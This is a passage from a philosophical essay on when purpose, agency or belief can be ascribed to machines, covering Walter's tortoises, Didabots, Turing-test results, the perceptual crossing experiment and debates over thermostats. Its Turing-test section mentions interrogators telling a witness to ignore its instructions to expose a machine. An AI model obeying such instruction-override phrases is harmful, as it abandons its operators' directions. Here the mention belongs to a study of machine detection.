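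In a 1950 article, W. Grey Walter described how his robot tortoise behaved in front of a mirror, under the heading "Self-recognition". *W. Grey Walter's Tortoises*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, excerpts the article. The tortoise's sensor picks up the reflection of its lamp and the tortoise heads for it, but the same signal switches the lamp off. The reflection disappears, the lamp comes back on, and the cycle repeats, so the tortoise flickers and jigs in front of the glass. Walter suggested that if an animal behaved like this, one might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness.

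According to a picture archive that Holland edited, Walter first fitted the lamp to show when the steering was working. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reassesses the tortoises using Walter's unpublished notes and photographs. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, another Cyberneticzoo page, discusses the well-known picture of Elsie at the mirror. A candle on her back traced her path for the camera, and a caption on the page suggests that she was probably responding to the candlelight rather than to her own lamp. Unlike the lamp, a candle does not go out when light reaches the sensor, so if the caption is right, the picture does not show the cycle that Walter described. However, the picture records only one run, and the lamp may still have worked as he said on others.

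Suppose the light did flicker. The flicker would then show that the light was the tortoise's own, because a lamp across the room does not go out when the tortoise detects it. But only an observer could use this sign, since the tortoise's circuit has no part that responds to flicker as such or steers differently because of it. Walter himself mentioned that a white surface could set off the same response. To call this self-recognition, one would at least want the difference between its own light and another light to affect what the tortoise does next.

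### Whether a simple rule excludes a purpose

Every purpose that anyone carries out has some mechanism behind it, so we cannot conclude that the Didabots are not really cleaning up just because they only follow two rules. If a neuroscientist traced every nerve impulse in a man clearing a table, she would find cells responding to other cells, and he would still be clearing the table on purpose. Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent, does not require any particular mechanism. The fortified ascription of *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy* needs only a tested hypothesis about the mechanism. We know the Didabots' mechanism, but we still need to know what kind of mechanism would count against a purpose.

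Simplicity alone does not rule out a purpose. *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute*, from the Natural Robotics Lab, reports ten trials in which five small robots gathered 20 objects. After ten minutes, an average of 86.5% of the objects were in one cluster. These robots are at least as simple as the Didabots, but the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that would bring objects together, so the robots have that controller because it gathers things. If that is enough for a purpose, a very simple machine can have one, though one can still ask whether the purpose is the machine's or the researchers'.

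We learn more from moving a sensor on the Didabots than from noting how simple they are. In a variant Pfeifer and Bongard describe, the front left sensor sits closer to the middle. A cube straight ahead now stimulates it, so the robot turns away instead of pushing the cube, and no heaps form. The program and the arena are unchanged. Pfeifer and Bongard give no figures for this variant, but the result follows from the rule and the geometry.

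This rules out the idea that the program alone produces heaps. It also counts against the idea that a goal of tidiness guides the robots, because they could still push cubes but did nothing to make up for the change. The failure alone would be weak evidence, since a man who has lost his glasses may stop clearing the table and still want it clear. But he would probably feel around for the plates or ask for help, whereas nothing in the Didabots' two rules could make them try another way. Others have since developed this kind of intervention into a formal test for goals. Such an intervention is most informative when we know what else the system could have done.

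Moving the sensor doesn't settle whether the robots have some other purpose, such as avoiding obstacles. They avoid obstacles better after the change, because they no longer run into cubes head-on. An engineer who wanted robots that avoid obstacles would say the change repaired them, while one who wanted heaps would say it broke them. The two engineers would also disagree about what the original robots did autonomously, since ISO defines autonomy by a machine's intended tasks.

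## Two blindfolded people and a decoy: adding the mechanism to the judgement

The people who watched the Didabots could have asked to see the program. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which the judge has to decide without looking inside. In the first version of his imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's written questions, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often if a machine took the man's part. He wanted this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too unclear to discuss.

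In the version that became standard, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time and picks the one she believes is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 such games of up to five minutes. When they instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. When they left out the persona and told the model only to convince the interrogator that it was human, interrogators chose it 36% of the time. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23% of its games.

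A few lines about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's success. If the model had the ability all along and only needed the right instructions to show it, then the interrogators who rejected it without the persona were judging its style. The reason they gave most often was how the witness wrote, and many could say only that one answer felt right. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures human behaviour and inference at least as much as machines.

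In *Ascriptional and ‘genuine’ autonomy*, Rohde and Stewart object that such a test stops at the judge's impression, and they make the same objection to Dennett's intentional stance. They think a scientist can go further and ask what produced that impression. To show how, they use an experiment on human touch from the University of Technology of Compiègne, in which Stewart took part.

### The perceptual crossing experiment

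Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published the experiment in 2009 in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. They wanted to know how little a person can feel and still recognise that someone else is there. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) gives the details.

Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms. Each has one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a small pad of pins. Moving the mouse left or right moves a sensor, four pixels wide, along a line that both people share. The line is 600 pixels long and its ends join up, so nobody reaches an edge. The pins rise when the sensor is over something and drop when it isn't, and they feel the same whatever the sensor has met. Each person can meet three things:

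- The partner's sensor. When the two sensors overlap, both people feel the pins.
- A fixed object. Each person has one, in a different place, and cannot feel the other's.
- A decoy. It stays exactly 50 pixels to the right of the partner's sensor and copies every movement the partner makes. The partner feels nothing when someone touches it.

*Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares touching the partner to meeting someone's eyes, and touching the decoy to looking at someone who is looking away.

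Ten pairs took part, in three sessions of five minutes. Their task was to click the mouse whenever they thought they had met their partner. They knew that there was a fixed object and a moving one, but not that the moving one copied their partner. Lenay and Stewart sorted the clicks by what the person had touched in the two seconds before:

| What the person touched | Share of clicks | Share of contacts | Clicks relative to contacts |
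|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 66% | 52% | 1.26 |
| Decoy | 23% | 15% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 11% | 33% | 0.33 |

People clicked on the partner almost three times as often as on the decoy because they had touched the partner about three and a half times as often. The click shares in the first column are therefore not evidence that people recognised each other, which would be remarkable, as the partner and the decoy move identically. The last column divides the share of clicks by the share of contacts, to show how readily each kind of contact led to a click. People were about four times as likely to click after touching something that moved as after touching the fixed object, but they clicked at least as readily after touching the decoy as after touching the partner. With only ten pairs, the gap between 1.26 for the partner and 1.51 for the decoy may mean nothing, but it doesn't show that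 people favoured the partner.

### Why people keep meeting each other

Explaining the clicks therefore requires explaining the contacts. Lenay and Stewart found that people explore the line by turning back after each touch to find the thing again. What happens next depends on whether the other person felt the touch too.

Suppose Anna is at pixel 200 and moving right, while Ben is at 210 and moving left. They cross near 205, and both feel the pins. Each overshoots a little and turns back, so they cross again, feel the pins and turn back. This can continue for a long time, perhaps with the pair drifting along the line together. Neither has to know where the other is. Lenay and Stewart call this an attractor, a pattern of movement that the pair tends to stay in once they reach it.

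Now suppose Ben is at 150 and moving right, with his decoy at 200, and Anna is at 210 and moving left. She meets the decoy near 205 and turns back. Ben's own sensor is near 155, where there is nothing to feel, so he keeps moving right and the decoy moves with him. Anna may catch up with it and touch it once or twice more, but her touches won't bring it back.

She can still be unlucky. If Ben's fixed object is at 155, he will go back and forth over it, and the decoy will go back and forth near 205. Anna then keeps touching something that moves and stays close to her, and she is as likely to click as if it were Ben. According to Lenay and Stewart, people mostly clicked when they had felt many touches within two seconds from something they could not pin down to one place. This is a sensible rule for finding a person, who moves about but tends to stay nearby, but it fails when the decoy does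 the same.

Lenay and Stewart conclude that the individuals fail at the task while the pair succeeds. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) sets out a rival, individualist reading, in which the click is one person's judgement that something is moving and the interaction only supplies more contacts with the partner. On this reading, interaction cannot be part of the judgement, because people also click on the decoy, when no interaction is going on. The dispute is largely about what to call recognition. Both sides accept that people touched each other more often because both turned back, and that they did not pick out their partner from the feel of single contacts.

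Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka reproduced the effect in a simulation. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find small artificial neural networks that would steer two agents towards each other on a similar line. The agents stayed with each other and lost the decoy, for the same reason as Anna and Ben. They had more trouble with the fixed object, because moving back and forth over it produces much the same sequence of touches as crossing with a partner. The length of each touch helped them, because two sensors moving in opposite directions pass each other quickly, which made a touch from the partner shorter than one from a stationary object.

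The simulation shows that turning back is enough to keep two agents together, even if neither has any idea of another agent. It cannot show that people use only this method, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with Braitenberg's vehicles.

### When people do tell the partner from the decoy

Later experiments show that people can succeed at this task under different conditions. Lenay and Stewart gave 20 participants headphones in place of the pins, with a different sound for each kind of object: a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell. They shuffled the sounds between sessions, and the participants had to work out which belonged to the partner. Participants matched all three sounds correctly in 60 of the 80 results, and they identified the partner 85% of the time in the last two sessions. Because each contact made a sound, people could notice which one kept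 coming back to them.

In those last two sessions the decoy replayed the partner's movements from an earlier session instead of copying them live. Lenay and Stewart found no significant difference between the two kinds of decoy, but the replays always came last, so practice could have hidden a difference.

Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami went back to a plain touch signal, told the pairs that they were working together and allowed each person one click per trial. Deschamps and colleagues report that these participants did distinguish the partner from the decoy. Both members of a pair often clicked correctly within a short time of each other, though neither could tell that the other had clicked. They had also taken turns more in those trials. In a follow-up, *The Feeling Is Mutual*, a person's sense of the other's presence was clearer when both had recognised each other, but not when only one had.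 An individualist can reply that two people who each made a correct judgement would produce the same joint clicks. Deschamps and colleagues find this unconvincing because it leaves the timing to coincidence. But two people in the same back-and-forth receive the same evidence at the same moments, so an individualist can explain the timing without coincidence.

### Machine impostors

In all these experiments the partner was a person. Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection*, sometimes replaced the partner with a bot. They call their experiment a minimal Turing test because it uses no language. Participants communicated only by moving a shape on a screen, and had to decide whether a human or a bot was moving the other shape. The bots copied movements from earlier interactions, and were harder to detect when they copied the participant's own partner.

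Pairs of people often settle on a convention, such as repeating a little dance that worked last time. Once a bot can repeat the dance, the dance no longer proves who is there, and people have to test whether the other shape responds to something new. *Sample Project*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, concludes that bots which mine personal data online may become harder to recognise, but that reciprocal interaction should remain a powerful way to detect them.

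This is plausible for bots that replay the past, since a recording cannot respond. It is doubtful for bots that respond live, as GPT-4.5 did in its chats and Di Paolo's simulated agents did on their line. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* describes a virtual reality test of such an agent, in which people identified their partner correctly in about 74% of interactions. The researchers suspect that people could recognise the agent because it could not sustain rapid changes of speed, which a better model could fix. Reciprocity shows that something is responding to you, which both people and machines can do.

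### From a first impression to a fortified ascription

In Rohde and Stewart's proposal, a scientist starts with an ordinary impression, for example that a system is intelligent or autonomous. She then forms a serious hypothesis about the generative mechanism, the process that produces the behaviour behind the impression. She works out what else would happen if the hypothesis were right, and checks whether it does. Finally, she keeps, changes or gives up her original judgement. If the judgement survives, it is a fortified ascription.

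Someone who tells ELIZA "I am unhappy" and is asked how long he has been unhappy may feel understood. A sceptic suspects that the program looks for "I am" and copies whatever follows into a stock question. If so, when the user types "I am a Tuesday", it should ask how long he has been a Tuesday. If it does, the user has good reason to stop thinking that it understood him, even though the first exchange hasn't changed. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators ran similar tests, typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its instructions, and they were the most accurate. Jones and Bergen caution that these interrogators may simply have been more skilful.

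In the crossing experiment, adding the mechanism changes the explanation but not the first impression. The total number of clicks suggests that each person can recognise the other by touch. If people did this by detecting something special in the partner's movements, they should click more often per contact with the partner than with the decoy, and they didn't. If both people instead turn back after a touch, they should touch each other more often than the decoy, which they did, and the simulation confirms that this mechanism can work. People were usually right when they clicked, but an observer would have been wrong to credit each of them with a special ability to detect persons.

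Rohde and Stewart also see a use for computer models when people doubt that a mechanism could work at all. Their example is the Baldwin effect, the idea that what animals learn during their lives can influence how their species evolves. The idea was suspect because it resembled Lamarck's theory that parents pass on traits they have acquired. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated a population in which learning sped up evolution even though parents passed on only their genes. This removed the suspicion, but biologists still had to find out where the effect occurs in nature.

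Rohde and Stewart still call the result an ascription, because an observer chose the property to look for, framed the hypothesis and decided what would count as a test. As constructivists, they think no judgement can escape this. A better hypothesis may also overturn the judgement later. But the judgement now has a reason behind it that other people can check, and it can be shown to be wrong.

### Which mechanisms count, and who describes them

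Even when we know the mechanism, we still have to decide whether it is a mechanism of autonomy, and researchers disagree about that. Froese and colleagues complain that artificial life has no agreed definition of autonomy, which makes progress hard to measure. In *Autonomy: What is it?*, her introduction to the journal issue containing Rohde and Stewart's paper, Boden (2008) warned readers not to expect the issue's clarifications of the term to be equivalent or even consistent.

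The best reply is that the scientist can first choose a concept of autonomy and say which findings would count against ascribing it to the system. For example, a hidden operator would count against operational autonomy, and factory-made parts would count against constitutive autonomy. People who prefer another concept can then reject hers without disputing her findings. Specifying the concept in advance makes the ascription testable, but fortified ascription still does not determine which concept to use.

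Choosing the mechanism too narrowly is also a danger. Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. A list of approved mechanisms drawn from animals would exclude such a machine from the start. It is safer to specify a mechanism by what it does. For example, the description "each one's response brings the other back" applies to two people and to two simulated agents, whatever they are made of.

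A constructivist might object that "contact" and "turning back" are observers' words too, like the engineer's words for the Didabots. But in both cases, the description of the mechanism leads to predictions that the first impression does not. Suppose Ben also felt the pins whenever Anna touched his decoy. He would turn back, the decoy would turn back with him, and Anna should meet it repeatedly. The hypothesis about turning back therefore predicts that the number of contacts with the decoy will rise towards the number with the partner. An observer would still have to describe the outcome, but her choice of words would not affect it.

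Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to reduce the observer's part further. They look for agency in a loop within the system, where the system groups its detailed states into a few broader ones, which then influence the detailed states. If a system does this, the grouping is part of its own organisation and does not come from the researcher. The researcher must still identify the loop and could do so wrongly.

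The harder problem is that nobody doubted that the 20 people in the original experiment were agents. Rohde and Stewart can answer that a method should be tried out where the answer is known, as a new thermometer is checked in melting ice. But melting ice is a good check because a faulty thermometer would give the wrong reading, whereas no result of the crossing experiment could have shown that the participants were not agents. The experiment does still show that a correct impression can come with a wrong explanation, and that data can separate the two.

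The mechanism the experiment uncovered would not have helped to decide that either, because the simulated agents have it too. Two machines that only turned back after each touch would probably keep each other in place on the line in the same way, and few people would call them agents for that reason alone. The experiment therefore supports the advice to look for the mechanism, but the mechanism it found is evidence only of mutual responsiveness.

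## The thermostat: whether a purpose belongs to the device or to its description

Nobody doubted that the people in the crossing experiment had purposes. The open question was how they achieved them. Anyone can learn how a thermostat works, but people dispute whether it has a purpose at all.

The thermostat is an old device. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, quotes a letter of 1624 about the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel, who claimed to have built a furnace that kept a fire at any desired heat. A modern thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. The Didabots did not compensate for changes like this, so there is more reason to attribute a purpose to the thermostat than to them.

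### Purpose as feedback

Early twentieth-century scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of events by the ends they serve, because it seemed to let a future goal cause an earlier action. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to make it scientifically acceptable again. The paper grew out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

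The rescue depends on negative feedback, which means that the distance from a goal controls what the device does next. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room's temperature is *T*. The error is

e = 20 − T.

The thermostat turns the heater on when *e* reaches 1 and off when *e* reaches −1. The heater raises *T*, which reduces *e*. At every step the cause comes before the effect, and the room still ends up near 20 degrees.

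Rosenblueth and colleagues give a target-seeking torpedo as their example of an intrinsically purposeful machine, and do not mention thermostats. A clock does not qualify, even though its maker had a purpose in building it, because its hands do not move towards any final state. Rosenblueth and colleagues also require the machine to supply the energy for what it does. Without this condition, an unheated room would qualify, because its temperature moves towards the temperature outside, and moves faster the greater the difference.

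They thought the same analysis would explain failures in machines and people. If a machine that steers towards a light overshoots, it corrects more strongly the other way, and the swings can grow until it misses the light altogether. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, has similar trouble bringing a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback.

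However, the paper is ambiguous about whether purpose belongs to the machine or to an observer's description of it. It defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which makes purpose sound like an observer's reading. But it also calls some machines "intrinsically purposeful" and says that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

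### Taylor's objection and the reply

The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper on nearly every point. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that the paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing relative to its surroundings, so a still object counts as behaving whenever other things move around it. He later pointed out that Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed almost the same theory of purpose in 1917, with the thermostat as an example.

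Taylor's main objection was that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When a thermostat turns on the heater, the room warms to 20 degrees and the gas bill goes up. Both are results of what the thermostat did, but Taylor would say that we call the 20 degrees its goal because we wanted a warm room.

Feedback gives temperature a special place in how the thermostat works. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room cools, but the temperatures at which it switches stay the same if the price of gas doubles, and whether or not there is a cat. One can therefore discover the role of temperature without asking anybody what they wanted.

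Taylor's other objection is harder for the 1943 definition to answer. A person can search a drawer for matches that are not there. She plainly has a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that signals from the goal must guide the behaviour at some point, and missing matches cannot send signals. This kind of case is less of a problem for the thermostat than for the definition. On a very cold night a weak heater may never bring the room to 20 degrees, but the thermostat still compares each reading with its setting and keeps the heater on.

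In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to have rejected almost everything in their paper. They asked him to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a driver. They thought science could use the concept of purpose only if a purpose showed in the act itself, whatever carried it out.

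The man on the road should jump aside whether a driver or a mechanism is chasing him. But he might stop a driver by shouting that he is the wrong man, which would not work on a mechanism that only tracks moving objects. The two would therefore behave differently over a wider range of circumstances than one chase. This supports Rosenblueth and Wiener's method of judging purpose by behaviour, although it weakens the chase as an example.

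In reply, Taylor proposed that someone acts purposefully if she wants something and acts as she does because she believes it will help her get it. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If someone can believe something without having thought about it, it is no longer obvious that a thermostat has no beliefs.

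### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that a thermostat had three beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguished whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine from whether it is useful, two questions that people tend to confuse. He considered the ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it.

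McCarthy's thermostat works like the one above, switching at one degree either side of the setting. He ascribes three beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He also ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle, who admired McCarthy's courage, recalls asking him what his thermostat believed and being told these three beliefs.

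McCarthy wrote *B(s, p)* for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, and listed what makes one choice of *B* better than another. The beliefs should be consistent, change sensibly with new observations, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. There should also be as few of them as possible. This rules out beliefs for a stone, because they would not help explain anything it does. The thermostat has no belief about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language, not the thermostat's.

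He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat but hardly useful, because people understand thermostats without doing so. He kept the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. It was more useful in his own house, which had several thermostats. When the upstairs was too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither belief was wrong; a controller had tried to shut off the water and failed because a valve was stuck. Talking about beliefs helped him distinguish a thermostat that misread the temperature from one that read it correctly but had no effect.

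McCarthy's test for legitimacy is more demanding than he allows. If a woman believes that her room is too cold, we expect her to say so when asked, to put on a jumper or shut the window, and to change her mind if she learns that she has a fever. When we say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, we expect only that it will send one signal to the furnace. The two ascriptions share some information, but it is a small part of what we learn about the woman. McCarthy could reply that he ascribes mental qualities one at a time and makes no claim about the rest.

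### Predicting the thermostat in three ways

Dennett gave a more general account of when such descriptions are true. He distinguished three ways of predicting how something will behave, called the physical, design and intentional stances. Suppose someone opens a window and the room cools from 20 degrees to 18.

- From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the arrangement of the parts. Inside an older thermostat is a strip of brass bonded to a strip of steel. Brass shrinks more than steel as it cools, so the strip bends, touches a contact and completes a circuit. The current opens the gas valve.
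- From the design stance, one assumes that the device works as its designers meant it to. It is a thermostat set to 20, such thermostats switch on at 19, and so the heater will be on. One need not know what is inside.
- From the intentional stance, one treats the device as a rational agent. It wants the room to be at 20 degrees, it believes that the room is colder than that, and turning on the heater is the only thing it can do about it. So it will turn on the heater.

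The three predictions agree when the thermostat works, but they take different amounts of effort and carry different risks of error. If the contact has corroded, someone who uses the physical stance and knows about the corrosion will correctly expect the heater to stay off. Someone who uses either of the other two stances assumes that everything works and will wrongly expect the heater to turn on.

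In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett holds that being a believer consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. If such predictions reliably succeed, that success makes it true that the system has beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover. This is a stronger claim than most people would make. They would take successful prediction as evidence for beliefs, much as accurate weather forecasts are evidence for a theory of the atmosphere.

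Dennett requires the intentional stance to give us predictive power that we did not have before. Without this condition, the stance would seem to apply to far too many things. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict correctly that it will not move, but we already knew that. The thermostat only just passes this test, if it does, because the design stance predicts its behaviour about as well.

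Dennett accepts that a thermostat is at the bottom of a scale, on which he thinks there is no point where real belief begins. A simple thermostat's states are barely about rooms, since the same box could control a fish tank or, with a different sensor, the speed of a boat. If an engineer adds sensors for the windows, the people in the house and the fuel supply, the device would work with fewer other things, and its states are more definitely about this particular house. He also thinks the predictions succeed because the behaviour has a real pattern, a regularity that makes a short description possible.

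### "As-if" intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a belief or a wish is about something. Searle thinks a thermostat has none. He compares "I am thirsty" with "my lawn is thirsty". A thirsty person has a state that really is about water. The second sentence is a figure of speech, because the lawn only behaves as if it were thirsty. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality, and he insists that it is the absence of intentionality, not a weak kind of it.

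He supports this with a reductio. If behaving as if one had a goal were enough for having a mind, everything would have one. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and had cleverly found the easiest route.

Dennett replies that nothing has the intrinsic intentionality that Searle says the lawn lacks. He describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When it detects one, it goes into a certain state, and we naturally say that this state means "here is a quarter". Somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where its new owners use it for a local coin of the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but because it has a new job, the same state now means "here is a quarter-balboa". Dennett argues that people are in the same position. Natural selection shaped our brains for certain jobs, and what our internal states are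 about depends on those jobs. The running water doesn't count against his view either, because gravity already predicts where it will go.

The example shows that a state can get its meaning from outside and still have real effects, so engineers giving the thermostat its job does not prove that its goal is fake. But it doesn't answer Searle's main objection, which ties intentionality to consciousness. For him, a state counts as a belief or desire only if it is at least the kind of state that could be conscious, and nothing in a thermostat is. Dennett rejects that condition. The two could agree on every temperature at which the thermostat switches, and that it feels nothing, and still disagree about whether to call its state a belief.

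Searle's objection weakens McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has three beliefs more than it weakens the idea that purpose is feedback. A device could steer a room towards a temperature without having a state that deserves to be called a belief, just as a plant grows towards light without one.

### Four choices behind one verdict

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, discusses the thermostat without referring to beliefs. Drawing largely on Barandiaran and colleagues, Abel and colleagues define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make an independent choice before applying each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

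What one is judging depends on where one draws the system's boundary. McCarthy considered a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. If the boundary runs around the box on the wall, the system still responds to the cold as before. If the boundary includes the furnace, the system no longer responds, since the room can freeze without any change in the heating. McCarthy still wanted to say that the box knows the room is cold, because this would help whoever came to repair it.

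To decide whether the thermostat is the source of its action, an observer has to choose causal variables, the quantities whose effects on one another she will trace. Abel and colleagues give the example of a wrecking ball knocking down a wall, where the energy comes from the ball and the decision from its operator. If the observer chooses only the room's temperature, the switch and the heater as variables, the switching starts in the thermostat. If she adds the householder who turned the dial to 20 this morning, she can trace the switching back to him and treat the thermostat as passing on his decision.

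Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer who counts any constant result as a goal will say that the thermostat has the goal of setting the temperature to 20. If the observer instead counts a goal only when mentioning it helps explain the behaviour, the thermostat has none, because "the output is stuck at 20" is a full explanation. They add that under the more lenient standard even a rock could have a goal, such as convincing all observers that it is a rock.

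The example is unclear because the device could be broken in two ways. It may send the same signal whatever the weather, in which case the room will be too cold in January and too warm in July. Or it may ignore the dial but still bring the room to 20 degrees in every season. In that case something in it must be correcting for the weather, and it is a working thermostat with a broken dial. An observer could soon find out which fault it has by opening a window in January. Which fault it has is a fact about the device and does not depend on the observer's standard for what counts as a goal.

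One observer may call a device adaptive if its output changes when its input changes. By this standard, the working thermostat is adaptive and the one with the stuck signal is not. Another observer may require the rule itself to change with experience. By her standard, the working thermostat is not adaptive either, because it always responds the same way to the same reading and history. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Even the stuck thermostat, for example, keeps the room comfortable within a certain range of mild weather.

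### How far the argument goes

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

One gap in the argument is logical. Even if two frames disagree about the source of action or about adaptation in some systems, or many, it doesn't follow that frames disagree about every system. Special relativity offers a parallel. Two observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, but if one event caused the other, all observers agree on their order. Agency might be similar, with frames disagreeing about thermostats but agreeing about birds or stones.

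Whether there are any agreed cases depends on which frames are allowed. If every frame is allowed, a rock can be an agent, and so can anything else that does something, but that result depends more on the frames than on the rocks. Abel and colleagues avoid this at two points by referring only to "plausible" boundaries and variables. But if only some frames are plausible, there must be a standard for identifying them, so the choice is not entirely arbitrary.

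The four choices are also of different kinds. Drawing the boundary means choosing which object to judge. The box can work while the heating system doesn't, just as a car can have one weight with its trailer and another without it. Abel and colleagues concede that the boundary may be a special case. With goals and adaptation, the observers seem to be choosing definitions. A cook and a botanist do the same when one calls a tomato a vegetable and the other calls it a fruit, but this doesn't make being a fruit relative in the way that speed is.

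Physicists have a rule for converting between reference frames. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, she moves at 105 relative to the track. We can explain why the verdicts "adaptive, if any change counts" and "not adaptive, if the rule must change" differ, but we have no similar rule for calculating one from the other. A theory of reference frames for agency would need such rules for the comparison with physics to be more than an analogy, and the missing mathematics may help most in supplying them.

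### Whether relative means subjective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that it makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, so agency could no longer be an objective feature.

Whether a thermostat adapts depends on the frame an observer uses, but that does not make it a matter of opinion. A train's speed also depends on a frame, yet everyone who correctly measures it against the track, including the passengers, gets the same figure. Similarly, once two observers agree that any change of output counts as adaptation, one who calls the stuck thermostat adaptive is mistaken, because its output does not change.

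Kagan and colleagues are still right that we lose something if agency is relative, because the question "Is this an agent?" then has no answer until someone supplies a frame. They care about this because people use agency to decide what a system is responsible for and what we owe it. It would be uncomfortable if those decisions depended on an arbitrary choice of frame.

They propose instead to look at how a system processes information. A Class I system maps its input directly to its output and has no memory. A Class II system has internal states or transforms its input more radically, but by a rule that never changes. In a Class III system, the system's own activity changes the rule. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being Class III is not enough.

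They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. Engineers call a control "bang-bang" if it is always either fully on or fully off, which also describes an on/off thermostat. The difference might lie in memory. At 20 degrees, the heater in McCarthy's example is on if the room has been warming up from 19 and off if it has been cooling down from 21, so something has to store that one bit of history. The box on the wall may store it. But if the box only signals "too cold" and "too hot", and the furnace keeps following the last signal, the memory is in the furnace and the box has none. The box's class can therefore depend on how somebody divided up the wiring, so one has to draw a boundary around the system before classifying it.

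Kagan and colleagues' verdict is more stable than their classification, since a thermostat that doesn't learn falls short of Class III wherever its memory is. But the verdict changes if the boundary includes a householder who turns the dial up after every cold night, because the rule then changes with experience and the combined system reaches Class III. Kagan and colleagues make one of the four choices carefully, by defining what counts as adaptation, but they leave the boundary to whoever applies their test.

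### Choosing a frame by what it predicts

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary throughout their argument, but in their discussion they suggest that Dennett's intentional stance might become a principle for selecting frames by their power to predict or explain. If this works, "arbitrary" means only that the definition of agency does not settle the choice, though something else could.

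The principle gives the right result for the two thermostats, because it justifies a frame that attributes a goal only to the working one. Suppose someone opens a window, moves the device to a colder house, or replaces the gas boiler with an electric heater. In all three cases, the description "it switches the heater so as to hold 20 degrees" lets us predict when the working thermostat's heater will run longer and when it will stop. For the thermostat with the stuck signal, "the signal never changes" is enough to predict everything it will do, and adding a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

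A description by goals can help even someone who understands how thermostats work, although how much it helps depends on who is predicting. A child who knows nothing about circuits gains a lot from thinking that the thermostat wants the room warm, while the engineer who designed that thermostat gains nothing. If the gain came only from ignorance, a device would lose its goal once somebody understood its mechanism. McCarthy supplied part of the answer to this objection when he remarked that the beliefs he ascribed vary less from one thermostat to another than the mechanisms do. One thermostat bends a metal strip, another tips a drop of mercury in a glass tube, and another runs a program on a chip. Even if the engineer understands all three, she still needs the description by goals to say what they have in common and to predict how a fourth will behave without taking it apart.

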